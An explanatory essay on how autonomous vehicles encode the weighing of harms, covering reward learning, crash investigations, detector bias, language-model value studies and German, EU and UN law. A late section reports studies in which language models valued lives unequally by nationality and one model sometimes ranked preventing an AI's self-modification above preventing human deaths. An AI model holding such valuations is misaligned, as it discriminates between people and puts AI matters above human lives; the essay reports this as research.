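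Drivers' errors are harder to deal with. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function and a planner that turns the reward into behaviour. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A driver who regularly passes close to cyclists may be skilled and care little about them, or may care a great deal and judge distances badly. The driver may even want to hit cyclists and keep failing. All three explanations fit the driving, and watching the driver on more roads need not rule any of them out.

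Choosing the simplest explanation of a driver's behaviour is not enough to identify the driver's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann show that some of the simplest explanations are useless, such as one in which the driver's only goal is to do exactly what the driver does. They also argue that every reasonable explanation has a counterpart of similar complexity with exactly the opposite goals. Engineers therefore need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which observation cannot supply.

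Engineers can safely assume that drivers aren't trying to hit cyclists. But a driver who passes close to a cyclist may be careless or indifferent, and the two explanations imply very different weights for the cyclist's safety. To separate them, engineers have to assume, as a matter of judgement, which close passes are mistakes.

People make systematic errors in their choices, although the usual assumption is that they choose well apart from random noise. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that every realistic model of human behaviour will contain some error, and study how large the error in each common model can be before the inferred reward becomes wrong. They also note that inferred preferences need not be true if the aim is only to imitate people. A car could therefore learn to drive well from weights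 that badly misrepresent what its human teachers value.

In *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles*, Howard, Hawes and Kunze (2025) describe a method developed at Oxford for explaining traffic incidents. They fit weights on a driver's priorities to a single decision, so that the weights capture momentary lapses in judgement. A driver who drifts towards the car in front while looking at a phone might get a low weight on keeping a safe distance. That weight could help an investigator describe what happened, but it would be a bad one to copy into a self-driving car.

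Even when software learns weights from data, engineers set some of the numbers. *Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that learns a driving style for each driver at junctions without traffic lights. Its cost function still includes a desired safety margin between vehicles and constants that balance safety, efficiency and smoothness.

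### Asking people about accidents

Researchers can also ask people for their judgement, so they don't have to guess whether a driver made a mistake. The largest attempt is the Moral Machine, the MIT website where visitors choose between two outcomes of an imagined, unavoidable crash. According to Basl and Behrends, the scenarios test how people trade off men against women, elderly people against children, people against animals, and those who obey walk signals against those who don't.

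*The Moral Machine experiment* (Edmond Awad and colleagues, 2018) reports the results from about 40 million decisions that the site collected from people in 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing people rather than animals, more lives rather than fewer, and the young rather than the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.

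Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues turned such answers into a decision procedure in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), using data from 1.3 million visitors. Their system fits a set of weights to each visitor's choices, averages the weights, and uses the average to predict how everyone would vote on a new dilemma. In effect, it chooses the outcome with the highest weighted score. Suppose the averaged weights were −1 for each adult killed and −1.3 for each child. The car would then kill one adult to spare one child, but would kill one child to spare two adults. The vote produces a cost function whose weights may not match any individual voter's.

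Visitors to the site chose between outcomes that were certain, so we can learn little from their answers about how people judge risk. Björn Meder and colleagues studied risk in *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (2019), with 1,638 participants in two experiments. A car could brake in its lane or swerve, and either might lead to a collision. Participants' judgements varied considerably with the probabilities when these were known, and varied less when they were unknown. Participants tended to regard staying in the lane and braking as a reasonable default, even when it didn't minimise the expected harm. After a collision, hindsight also affected their opinion of staying in the lane less than their opinion of swerving.

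A weight for each victim can't capture that preference for staying in the lane, because it concerns what the car does as well as who gets hurt. A planner that used only the Moral Machine's weights would swerve whenever swerving reduced the expected harm even slightly, and many of Meder's participants would object.

People's answers also depend on the options they are given. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray argued in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020) that the Moral Machine forces people to discriminate. When participants could choose equal treatment, they generally wanted cars to ignore characteristics such as gender, age and status. A preference for saving the young may therefore show how people choose when they have to favour someone, rather than what they want a car to consider.

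Like Geisslinger's survey, the Moral Machine left out travel time. Visitors to the site could never choose to avoid a death by arriving 20 seconds later, so their answers can't be used to set the delay penalty.

### Comparing two clips

Comparisons of driving clips can include delay, because one clip may show a faster journey and the other a wider gap. Engineers usually turn the answers into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B:

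P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

A neural network assigns each clip a reward, R. If clip A's reward is 2 points higher than the other clip's, the model predicts that 88 per cent of people will choose A. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit people's answers, and a car can then learn to drive in ways that earn high rewards. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) includes such a reward model in tests of emergency braking and left turns.

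Rankings can also help software do better than the people it learns from. Quanta Magazine describes work by Scott Niekum, then at the University of Texas, in which a robot receives demonstrations ranked from worst to best and looks for what becomes more common as they improve. A person who ranks a close pass below a wide one shows the software that the close pass was a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann think software cannot learn this kind of judgement from observation alone.

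Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, apply comparisons to unavoidable crashes. Their software takes over from the normal driving system when braking can't prevent a collision, and either keeps the car on course or swerves left or right. It learns from this total reward:

R_total = 0.3 × R_base + 0.7 × R_learned + λ × R_explicit

The base reward encodes safety constraints, and the learned reward comes from people's comparisons. The explicit term is off by default, and engineers switch it on by setting λ to 1. In its utilitarian version, the penalty grows with the number of people injured. In its Kantian version, the car loses 100 points if it swerves and hits any pedestrian, because Mbrice and colleagues regard this as using a person as an obstacle.

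The researchers wrote 200 scenarios, using 160 for training and 40 for testing. Under their codebook, the correct utilitarian answer was always the action that hit the fewest pedestrians, and the correct Kantian answer was always to stay on course. The Kantian version learned its single answer reliably, which showed only that the training software worked.

The utilitarian version gave the correct answer in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5 per cent) with human feedback, while accuracy without it peaked at 90.3 per cent. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most people, and that the system learned ethics "as humans live it".

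The evidence for this is thin. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that they had only two raters, both from a college population. The trained system also never swerved left, although that was the correct answer in half of the 200 scenarios, so a program that always swerved left would have scored 50 per cent overall. People who admire self-sacrifice have no obvious reason to accept swerving right but never left. The reward model may instead have fitted noise in the raters' answers, which is how Mbrice and colleagues explain why the true score kept falling during training while the learned reward levelled off.

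Human feedback also did not remove the hand-set numbers. The engineers chose 0.3 and 0.7 and limited the learned reward to between −3 and 3, so the raters' opinion could change the total by at most 4.2 points, however strongly they felt about a death. The optional penalty of 100 is about 24 times as large, and Mbrice and colleagues chose that size so that no achievable reward could outweigh it. The penalty is the same whether the car swerves into one pedestrian or ten, and it never applies to a car that drives straight into a crowd.

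### A car that is unsure what people want

According to Quanta Magazine's summary of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should initially be uncertain what those preferences are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them.

The main argument for uncertainty is a game between Harriet, a person, and Robbie, a robot that could book her an expensive hotel room. Robbie estimates that the room is worth between −40 and +60 to her, with an average of +10. Doing nothing is worth 0. Suppose every value in the range is equally likely. If Robbie asks first, Harriet will accept the room when its value is positive and refuse it otherwise:

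value of asking = 60% × 30 + 40% × 0 = 18

Asking is worth 18 and booking without asking is worth 10, so Robbie asks. Russell and his collaborators proved that, in general, a robot will prefer to let the person decide unless it is certain what the person would do.

A car often has no time to ask, and then it can only use the information it already has. Suppose it considers collision penalties of 1 million and 100 million equally likely. For the cyclist, the lower penalty favours crossing the centreline and the higher one favours waiting. The best immediate choice is the one with the lowest expected cost:

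½ × 1 million + ½ × 100 million = 50.5 million

The car therefore acts as it would if the penalty were known to be 50.5 million, and it waits. If it had started with possible penalties of 1 million and 5 million, the average would be 3 million, below the 4 million at which waiting becomes worthwhile, and it would pull out. In an emergency, the designers' initial range of possible weights determines the car's choice, just as a fixed weight would.

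Uncertainty is more useful when the car can gain time. It can stay behind the cyclist and pass later, or slow down before a crossing with a poor view. It can also get information through its own movements. According to Quanta Magazine, self-driving cars in some experiments learned to back up slightly at four-way stops to invite human drivers to go first. But caution can also hold up traffic. Dorsa Sadigh, a computer scientist at Stanford, said she had often been stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stopped for something like a plastic bag.

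The designers can ask in advance, but they would still have to decide whom to ask. The hotel room affects only Harriet, whereas a passenger who tells the car to hurry is also making a decision for the cyclist. Russell himself names two difficulties, that people's behaviour is far from rational and that their preferences change. His gut feeling is that programmers could give harmful preferences less weight. That is reasonable, but programmers would again be choosing weights.

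### What the newest driving systems learn

Many recent systems use end-to-end models, in which a single neural network turns camera images directly into a path or steering commands. In a talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, said that one of the company's reasons for using such a model was that it had found human values very difficult to write in code. His example was a car that moves into an empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. A cost function would need one penalty for driving through the puddle and another for the risk of the oncoming lane, although anyone looking at the scene can tell what to do.

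Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes a post in which the VP calls such choices "mini-trolley problems" and says that robots trained on human data learn values aligned with those of humans. This is plausible for avoiding puddles, which drivers do every day, but much less convincing for choices that involve deaths. Teslarati reports that Tesla's fleet generates 500 years of driving a day. At an average of 30 mph and the US death rate, that would include one or two deaths each day. But Tesla can't store all of this data and keeps only selected examples, and a recording of a fatal crash rarely shows a driver choosing between two harms.

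Several companies add reinforcement learning after imitation, and some of their published reward functions contain a penalty for collisions. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that combines language and driving. The model first learns to predict paths from up to 80,000 hours of recorded driving in 25 countries, then learns to write a short explanation before it acts, such as that it is yielding to a car at a stop sign. Models such as GPT-5 write most of the example explanations. Human labellers remove illegal or unsafe driving from the examples, so they decide which human behaviour counts as a mistake.

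In the final stage, the model earns rewards for good explanations, for paths that match them, and for the quality of the path itself. NVIDIA gives the last of these as:

r = λ₁ × (distance from the human driver's path)² + λ₂ × (1 if the car collides, otherwise 0) + λ₃ × (jerkiness)

All three terms act as penalties. The second is the same whether the car hits a pedestrian or a parked van, and whether it is travelling at 10 km/h or 100 km/h. The explanations add no weighting, since the reward for matching them depends only on whether a car that "decides" to slow down does so.

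In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, the model with explanations had a close encounter with another road user in 3 per cent, and a model without them in 4 per cent. The difference is less than one scenario, so it is weak evidence that explanations make the car safer for other people.

Systems from late 2026 make similarly coarse distinctions. In *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), the collision term is −1 for contact with any obstacle, moving or not. Coming within 1.5 seconds of a collision and driving far off the road also score −1 each, before the engineers apply their weights. *AXE* (2026) describes a model that loses one point for a collision, for leaving the road or for crossing a boundary. Any of these ends the practice run, so the model also loses the points it could have earned afterwards. A crash near the start of a run therefore loses it more points than one near the end, regardless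 of who is hit.

*Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026) multiplies the collision penalty by the car's speed. Its engineers change the reward settings to produce conservative, moderate and aggressive driving. *DriveMLP* (2026) rewards a car for staying near an expert's position and speed, which comes closer to avoiding priorities altogether. But if the car strays too far, the run ends with a fixed penalty that the engineers chose.

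Hand-set weights also affect the simulated traffic a car practises in. Baidu's *Apollo World* (2026) trains simulated road users with penalties of 10 for hitting each other, 2 for coming too close and 0.15 for travelling too slowly. These penalties don't control Baidu's robotaxis, but a robotaxi's software may learn to leave small gaps if it trains among simulated drivers who do.

These systems are therefore trained with an encoded weight for collisions, but the published rewards for the car's own driving don't rank victims or value a death separately. As with EthicAR, the finished network need not contain even the collision penalty. The cars may still treat a cyclist differently from a traffic cone, because they also learn from people, who generally give cyclists more room. If a car avoids nearly all collisions, its driving will rarely show which collisions it would avoid at the expense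 of others.

Engineers also influence priorities when they decide what counts as a failure. Elluswamy showed an old recording in which a Tesla passed "maybe a bit too close to the pedestrian". In a simulation of the same scene, a newer network began to move away as soon as the pedestrian emerged from behind a car. Someone at Tesla had judged the original gap too small, but Elluswamy did not say how large it should have been.

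## Measuring the weights a finished system acts on

A network trained end to end may contain no passing distance or collision penalty for anyone to look up. Anyone who wants to know how a car with such a network weighs different harms has to infer it from other evidence, such as the reward function used in training, the car's errors in tests, and its crash record. This evidence reflects engineers' mistakes as well as their priorities, and it can be hard to tell the two apart.

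### Rewards that favour a crash over staying parked

A reward function is the easiest of these to check because nobody has to run the car. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 research papers on training driverless cars by reinforcement learning. For nine of the papers, they could estimate the total reward for two imaginary trips, one in which the car drives well but crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher score, though almost anyone would rather leave the car parked.

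A second test adds a trip that reaches its destination safely. If success scores higher than staying parked, and staying parked scores higher than crashing, there is some probability of success, p, at which setting off is exactly as good as staying put:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Suppose the total reward for a trip, G, is 0 if the car stays parked, 100 if the trip succeeds and −900 if the car crashes. Driving and staying parked then have the same expected reward when the probability of success, p, is 0.9. Driving has the higher expected reward if fewer than one trip in ten ends in a crash. If trips are 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, that threshold is one crash every 95 km.

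Knox and colleagues compared these distances with estimates for American drivers. None of the nine functions required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, whose risk of crashing they put at 37 times that of a sober one. The strictest function would have accepted 2,000 times as many crashes as the drunk teenager has. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

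The researchers who wrote these functions probably thought crashes mattered more than the small penalties suggest. All eight teams that described their design process adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably. A car that has just started learning crashes so often that a realistic penalty can teach it to stay still. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. A small penalty doesn't necessarily produce a dangerous car, because the car will still avoid a crash if doing so takes almost no extra time. The test measures how much danger is acceptable under the reward function, which may be far more than the trained car creates.

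Later reward functions have similar weaknesses. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes collision penalties that engineers set by hand, and reports that common formulas give a near miss the same score as a safe pass. *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2024) builds on an earlier function that subtracts 200 points for a crash and adds the car's speed in metres per second at every step. At the desired speed of 8 m/s, a car regains those 200 points in about 25 steps, while a parked car loses 0.1 points per step. The 2024 version also subtracts 200 points when the time to a collision is too short, so a car needs more steps to offset a crash.

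*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) sets different penalties for different victims. A car gains 25 points for arriving and loses 10 for hitting another vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If only these terms count, the indifference formula favours driving as long as the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist on fewer than 62.5 per cent of its trips. But safe reinforcement learning usually adds a limit on risk outside the reward, as EthicAR does. An auditor who looked only at the reward could therefore badly underestimate how careful the trained car is.

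The choice of reward affects how cars drive. In *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), a more detailed penalty for risk reduced the collision rate in dense simulated traffic from about 62 to 39 per cent, which is still far too high for public roads.

### Working backwards from a detector's errors

Bontempi's Ethics2vec is meant for systems whose reward function or cost function is secret. Suppose a tester shows a car's detector many objects, some of which are people. Lowering the threshold for braking makes the car brake for more of the people (a higher true positive rate) and also for more of the harmless objects (a higher false positive rate). Plotting the first rate against the second for every threshold gives a curve. At the threshold with the lowest expected loss, its slope is:

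slope = (L_FP / L_FN) × (P_N / P_P)

L_FP is the loss from a false alarm and L_FN the loss from missing a person. P_N is the share of detections that are harmless objects, and P_P is the share that are people.

Suppose the slope is 0.5 and one detection in 1,000 is a person. A million detections then include 1,000 people and 999,000 harmless objects. Lowering the threshold just enough to raise the false positive rate by 0.1 percentage points would cause 999 more needless stops. The true positive rate would rise by half as much, 0.05 points, so the car would brake for 0.5 more people on average. That is 1,998 needless stops for each extra person. If the original threshold is the best one, the engineers must be indifferent to this exchange, so they treat a miss as about 2,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

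The implied ratio depends heavily on where the car drives. If one detection in 100 were a person, the same detector and threshold would give a ratio of only about 200.

Bontempi tested the method on 20 simulated agents with different loss ratios and recovered the ratios. But he had given each agent the best threshold for its losses, so the test shows that the arithmetic works but not whether real engineers choose thresholds this way.

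The method also has practical difficulties. A tester who sees only whether the car brakes learns just one point on the curve. Finding the slope requires the detector's confidence scores, which a company may keep secret. One version of the method assumes that the scores for people and for harmless objects each follow a bell curve. Bontempi's printed formula for that case omits the ratio between the widths of the two bell curves, so it is correct only when they are equally wide.

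The method is even weaker for continuous choices such as speed. If a passenger cares about four kinds of risk, testers must find three independent ratios between the four weights, but the condition for the best speed gives them only one equation. They could get more equations by watching the car in more situations, but a single set of weights would satisfy them all only if the car drove optimally in every situation.

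### People the software misses

A detector can treat two groups differently even if its engineers weight them equally. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) cites earlier studies in which pedestrian detectors missed children more often than adults, and people with darker skin more often than people with lighter skin. It tests eight detectors, five designed specifically for pedestrians, and examines whether gaps between groups remain after allowing for how tall each person appears in the image. Allowing for size helps explain the gaps, since a child occupies fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance, but a missed child is in the same danger whatever the cause.

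Such a gap can have the same effect as a lower weight. Suppose a car brakes when its software estimates at least a 1 per cent probability that a person is in its path, and these estimates are accurate for adults but half as high as they should be for children. The car then brakes for a child only when the true probability reaches 2 per cent. By the formula for a braking threshold, it acts as if hitting an adult were 99 times as bad as a needless stop, and hitting a child only 49 times as bad.

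Nobody has decided that children matter less, though, and engineers can often correct the gap without making anyone worse off. Training the detector on more images of children may help it find more of them without raising more false alarms, whereas giving cyclists more weight may move risk to someone else. While they wait for a better detector, the engineers could also lower the threshold for everyone, though the car would then make more needless stops. If a company knows about the gap and decides not to lower the threshold, the gap is no longer just an error, because the company has put smoother journeys ahead of those children's safety.

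A robotaxi can also find people with lidar and radar, so it may not miss children more often than adults by the same margin as an image detector does. To learn how much extra danger a child faces, testers would have to measure how often the whole car fails to brake in time for children and for adults.

### What the Tempe logs revealed

In the Tempe crash, the radar on Uber's car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software did not plan to slow down for her until the last 0.2 seconds. Investigators found the explanation in the car's logs, and it was much more complicated than what someone might conclude from a video alone, that the software gave a pedestrian's life almost no weight.

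According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software never classified the woman pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It kept changing her classification between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier positions. It therefore repeatedly predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane, when she was walking into the car's path. This fault had much the same effect as giving a low weight to anyone who crossed the road in the middle of a block.

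Other settings limited how the car could respond once it recognised the emergency. Besides the one-second delay, the software would not brake hard unless that could prevent the collision altogether, and it limited how quickly the braking force could build up. The car hit the woman at about 63 km/h. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if it had begun braking as soon as it recognised the emergency, it would have hit her at about 56 km/h under the build-up limit then in place. With the same maximum braking but the higher build-up limit that Uber adopted afterwards, it would have hit her at about 37 km/h.

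Uber also removed the delay and allowed the car to brake hard to soften a crash. It told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased in tests at up to 25 mph. If so, the delay was waste rather than a trade-off at those speeds, because it endangered people while preventing hardly any needless stops. A method such as Ethics2vec, which assumes optimal settings, would have produced a misleadingly low weight on pedestrians. But the evidence is limited because Uber changed other parts of the software at the same time and the crash happened at a much higher speed.

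Better perception would probably have helped more than any change to the weights. When Uber ran the crash data through its September 2018 software, the simulated car recognised the pedestrian and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact.

Some of the decisions about risk were made outside the software, so an audit of the car's penalties and thresholds would have missed them. Uber had reduced the number of operators in each test car from two to one, and the NTSB found that managers rarely checked whether operators followed the rules. The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on a phone. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact.

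Cooper and Levy (2022) argue in *Fast or Accurate?* that regulators need tools for examining how long engineers let a car spend reconciling conflicting sensor readings before it acts, and for separating the effects of this choice from those of software bugs and hardware faults. Investigators could separate them in the Tempe case because the logs recorded the faulty predictions and the deliberate delay as separate events. But they did this only after a fatal crash, and they needed Uber's help to interpret the logs.

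### Crash rates by road user

Crash records reflect everything that affects safety, including faults that no test was designed to find. Waymo's *Safety Impact* compares the number of crashes the company's cars had through June 2026 with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The figures below are for crashes in which anyone reported an injury, regardless of who was at fault.

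| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

These very large improvements for people outside the car make it implausible that Waymo's cars protect their passengers by sacrificing pedestrians. The reduction is larger for pedestrians than for motorcyclists, but this does not show that the cars give pedestrians more weight, because with so few crashes chance alone could explain the difference. Assuming the expected numbers are exact, the 95 per cent range for the reduction is about 85 to 97 per cent for pedestrians and 63 to 92 per cent for motorcyclists.

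Even with far more data, a crash rate would not show how heavily a car's planner weighs injury against delay, because a car with excellent sensors will hit few pedestrians whether its planner treats a pedestrian's injury as a thousand or a million times as bad as a minute's delay. Waymo could estimate how the risk changes when its cars pass pedestrians slightly faster or closer by simulating those changes, but outsiders see only the results of the settings it chose.

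Rear-end crashes may be evidence of a trade-off, because a car that brakes readily for pedestrians may get hit from behind more often. They make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes and have fallen much less than the other types in the table. In 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. But Waymo's totals don't show how many of the drivers behind were simply following too closely, so they can't show how many rear-end crashes the company accepts to protect one pedestrian.

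The comparison also misses some ways of shifting risk. It counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo car, because police records of human drivers' crashes leave out vehicles that nothing touched. If a cyclist swerved to avoid a Waymo car and fell without touching it, the comparison would leave out the injury. Its categories also don't separate children from adults, so it can't show whether children benefit as much as everyone else.

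### Asking a language model whom to save

A crash record contains only the situations that a car has met. Researchers can ask a language model about any situation they like, and some driving systems, such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, now combine language with driving. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a model's answers to many such questions fit a consistent set of values. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, drawn from a list of 500, and fitted two numbers to each outcome, an average utility μ and a spread σ:

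P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The larger models' choices fitted this formula better, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as evidence of coherent values that nobody had programmed. They also calculated exchange rates between lives. The best-known result, as summarised in Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, is that GPT-4o valued the lives of Nigerians at roughly 20 times the lives of Americans. Of the newer models that Arctotherium tested with a similar method, only Grok 4 Fast valued lives roughly equally across race and sex.

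The figure of 20 is less direct than it sounds. No model said that it would let 20 Americans die to save one Nigerian. The researchers assumed that the utility of saving N people from a country is a + b × ln N, fitted a and b to the model's choices, and calculated the numbers at which two countries' utilities were equal. If b is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is:

exchange rate = exp((a₁ − a₂) / b)

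Suppose that a₁ − a₂ is 0.6 and b is 0.2. The exchange rate is then about 20. If the number of lives had twice as strong an effect on the model's choices, so that b was 0.4, the rate would be only about 4.5, with no change in a₁ − a₂. A very high exchange rate may therefore mean partly that the number of people saved has little effect on the model's choices.

The results also depend on how the question is asked. In later tests, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker when researchers rephrased the choice, and it consistently valued lives equally when it could pick a neutral option. People also tended to value lives equally when Bigman and Gray gave them that option.

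*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's exchange rates between outcomes depend on the task it is doing. Five models chose between 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented in seven regions of the world, either with no context or while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video blog script. The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed, but for the median pair the highest exchange rate across contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. For six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay, but it did so for none of the regions when it had no context.

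Some of that variation must be noise, because the highest of five estimates will always exceed the lowest. But in a related experiment on preferences between countries, changing the task affected one of the models much more than paraphrasing the question did. If a model's exchange rate between lives depends on whether it is writing an essay or a news article, that rate is a poor guide to what the model would do in a car.

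It is also unclear whether these preferences affect anything besides the models' answers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) confirmed that seven models ranked lives consistently by traits including nationality and religion. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports and to translate texts, promising that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who did not know what the sponsor had promised preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. When the researchers just urged the models to try hard, the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models had been able to do better.

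This is good evidence that the rankings do not motivate a model's work, but it does not rule out an effect on direct decisions about people. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations. For a system that both answers questions and drives, engineers could ask how much room it would leave a cyclist and then measure how much it leaves in simulation. If the answer and the measurement differed, the measurement would better indicate the danger to the cyclist.

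## What the law requires, forbids and leaves unsaid

Testers can rarely infer a car's priorities from its driving, so it is hard to check whether a car obeys a law about them. Germany and the European Union have nevertheless forbidden certain ways of weighing people's lives against each other. They and other lawmakers also compare driverless cars with human drivers.

### Germany and the counting of victims

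In 2017 a German government commission on the ethics of automated driving published 20 rules. For unavoidable accidents, the commission prohibited distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but thought general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Under the rules, people who create the risk of a journey must not sacrifice people who have no part in it.

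In 2021 the German parliament added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act. It requires a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system that prevents and reduces harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of what could be harmed and put human life first. If every option endangers someone's life, the system may not weigh people by personal characteristics.

A car may therefore not prefer a child to a pensioner in such an emergency, and it must hit a parked van rather than a person. The Act does not settle whether it may hit one person to avoid hitting two. The wording suggests that it may, because the size of a group is not a personal characteristic of anyone in it. A planner that adds up the risks to everyone, as the Munich planner does, takes the number of people into account, so a ban on doing that would make most such planners illegal.

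The argument against counting lives comes from the commission's ban on offsetting them against one another and from German constitutional law. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law allowing the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner, partly because the state would be treating innocent passengers as objects. But the air force would be aiming at particular people, whereas engineers set a policy before anyone knows who will be in danger.

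That difference can matter to the people at risk. Suppose a car will one day have to hit either one of three people or the other two, and each of the three is equally likely to be the one alone. If the car always spares the larger group, each person has a 1 in 3 chance of dying. If it chooses between the groups at random, each has a 1 in 2 chance. All three therefore have good reason to prefer a car that spares the larger group.

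The argument is weaker on real roads, where some people are more likely to be alone than others. Cyclists usually ride alone, while cars often carry several people, so a policy of sparing the larger group would tend to disadvantage cyclists. German law probably allows this as a general policy, but it does not address this unfairness.

### What the EU forbids in an emergency

The EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles contain a similar ban. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a car facing an unavoidable choice between risks to human life must not weigh people by personal characteristics. Under the 2022 text, the protection of people outside the car also "shall not be subordinated" to the protection of people inside it. The current version of the regulation dates from 24 March 2026.

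In a cost function, this means the death of someone outside the car must count at least as much as a passenger's. The clause sets no upper limit, so engineers could give a cyclist's death three times the weight of a passenger's, but they could not give passengers the general priority that headlines about Mercedes described in 2016.

Both clauses are in the part of the regulation about emergencies. In ordinary traffic, the car must keep "appropriate distances" from other road users, adapt to the traffic around it, for example by not disrupting its flow, and give the highest priority to protecting human life. If protecting life strictly came before everything else, the car could never drive, because every trip carries some risk. The Commission presumably meant something weaker, but these clauses do not specify how much risk the car may take to avoid a given delay. The regulation is therefore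 most specific about how to weigh people in rare emergencies, although cars probably distribute much more risk among people through their speeds and the gaps they leave in everyday traffic.

Under the ban, a car must not "provide for" a weighting by personal characteristics, which plainly rules out code that gives some people more weight because of their age. It is less clear whether the ban covers a detector that misses children more often than adults, or a network that has learned from recordings to stop less readily for black pedestrians, since no engineer chose a weighting in either case.

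According to the same regulation, a car's strategy for avoiding or softening a collision should take people's vulnerability into account. Engineers can do this for pedestrians as a group without knowing anything about them as individuals. But a 70-year-old is also more vulnerable than a 20-year-old. A car that gave older pedestrians more room in ordinary traffic would probably be lawful, while one that chose to hit the 20-year-old rather than the 70-year-old in an emergency would not.

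One clause sets a numerical limit where the safety of passengers can conflict with that of other people. Unless traffic rules provide otherwise, a vehicle designed for standing or unrestrained passengers must keep its horizontal acceleration, including braking, to 2.4 m/s². A driverless bus braking at that rate needs about 14.5 metres to stop from 30 km/h, compared with about 5 metres at 7 m/s². If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead and the bus immediately brakes at the limit, it hits the pedestrian at about 17 km/h. Braking at 7 m/s² would avoid the collision, but standing passengers may fall. The Commission allows that exceeding the limit "might be appropriate" in an emergency, depending on the risks to both groups, but leaves the manufacturer to decide how many falls are worth accepting to avoid one such collision.

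The regulation's general test of safety is a comparison with human driving. A risk is unreasonable if the overall level of risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Because the test concerns overall risk, a car could pass it while making some people less safe. These figures are invented:

| Deaths per billion kilometres | Inside the vehicle | Outside the vehicle | Total |
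|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Driverless cars | 1 | 8 | 9 |

Two more people outside the vehicle die, but the total falls, so the risk is not unreasonable by this definition. If the company had put passengers first in emergencies, it would have broken the rule against subordinating outsiders. But the same figures could also arise if the cars protect passengers very well in a crash but often detect cyclists late.

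### The UN rules of 2026

The UN's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). It adopted two texts because countries approve vehicles in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's official approvals. A different but overlapping group of countries, including the United States, must put Global Technical Regulation No. 26 into their own law. Canada, for example, must do so through domestic regulation, as Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* explains.

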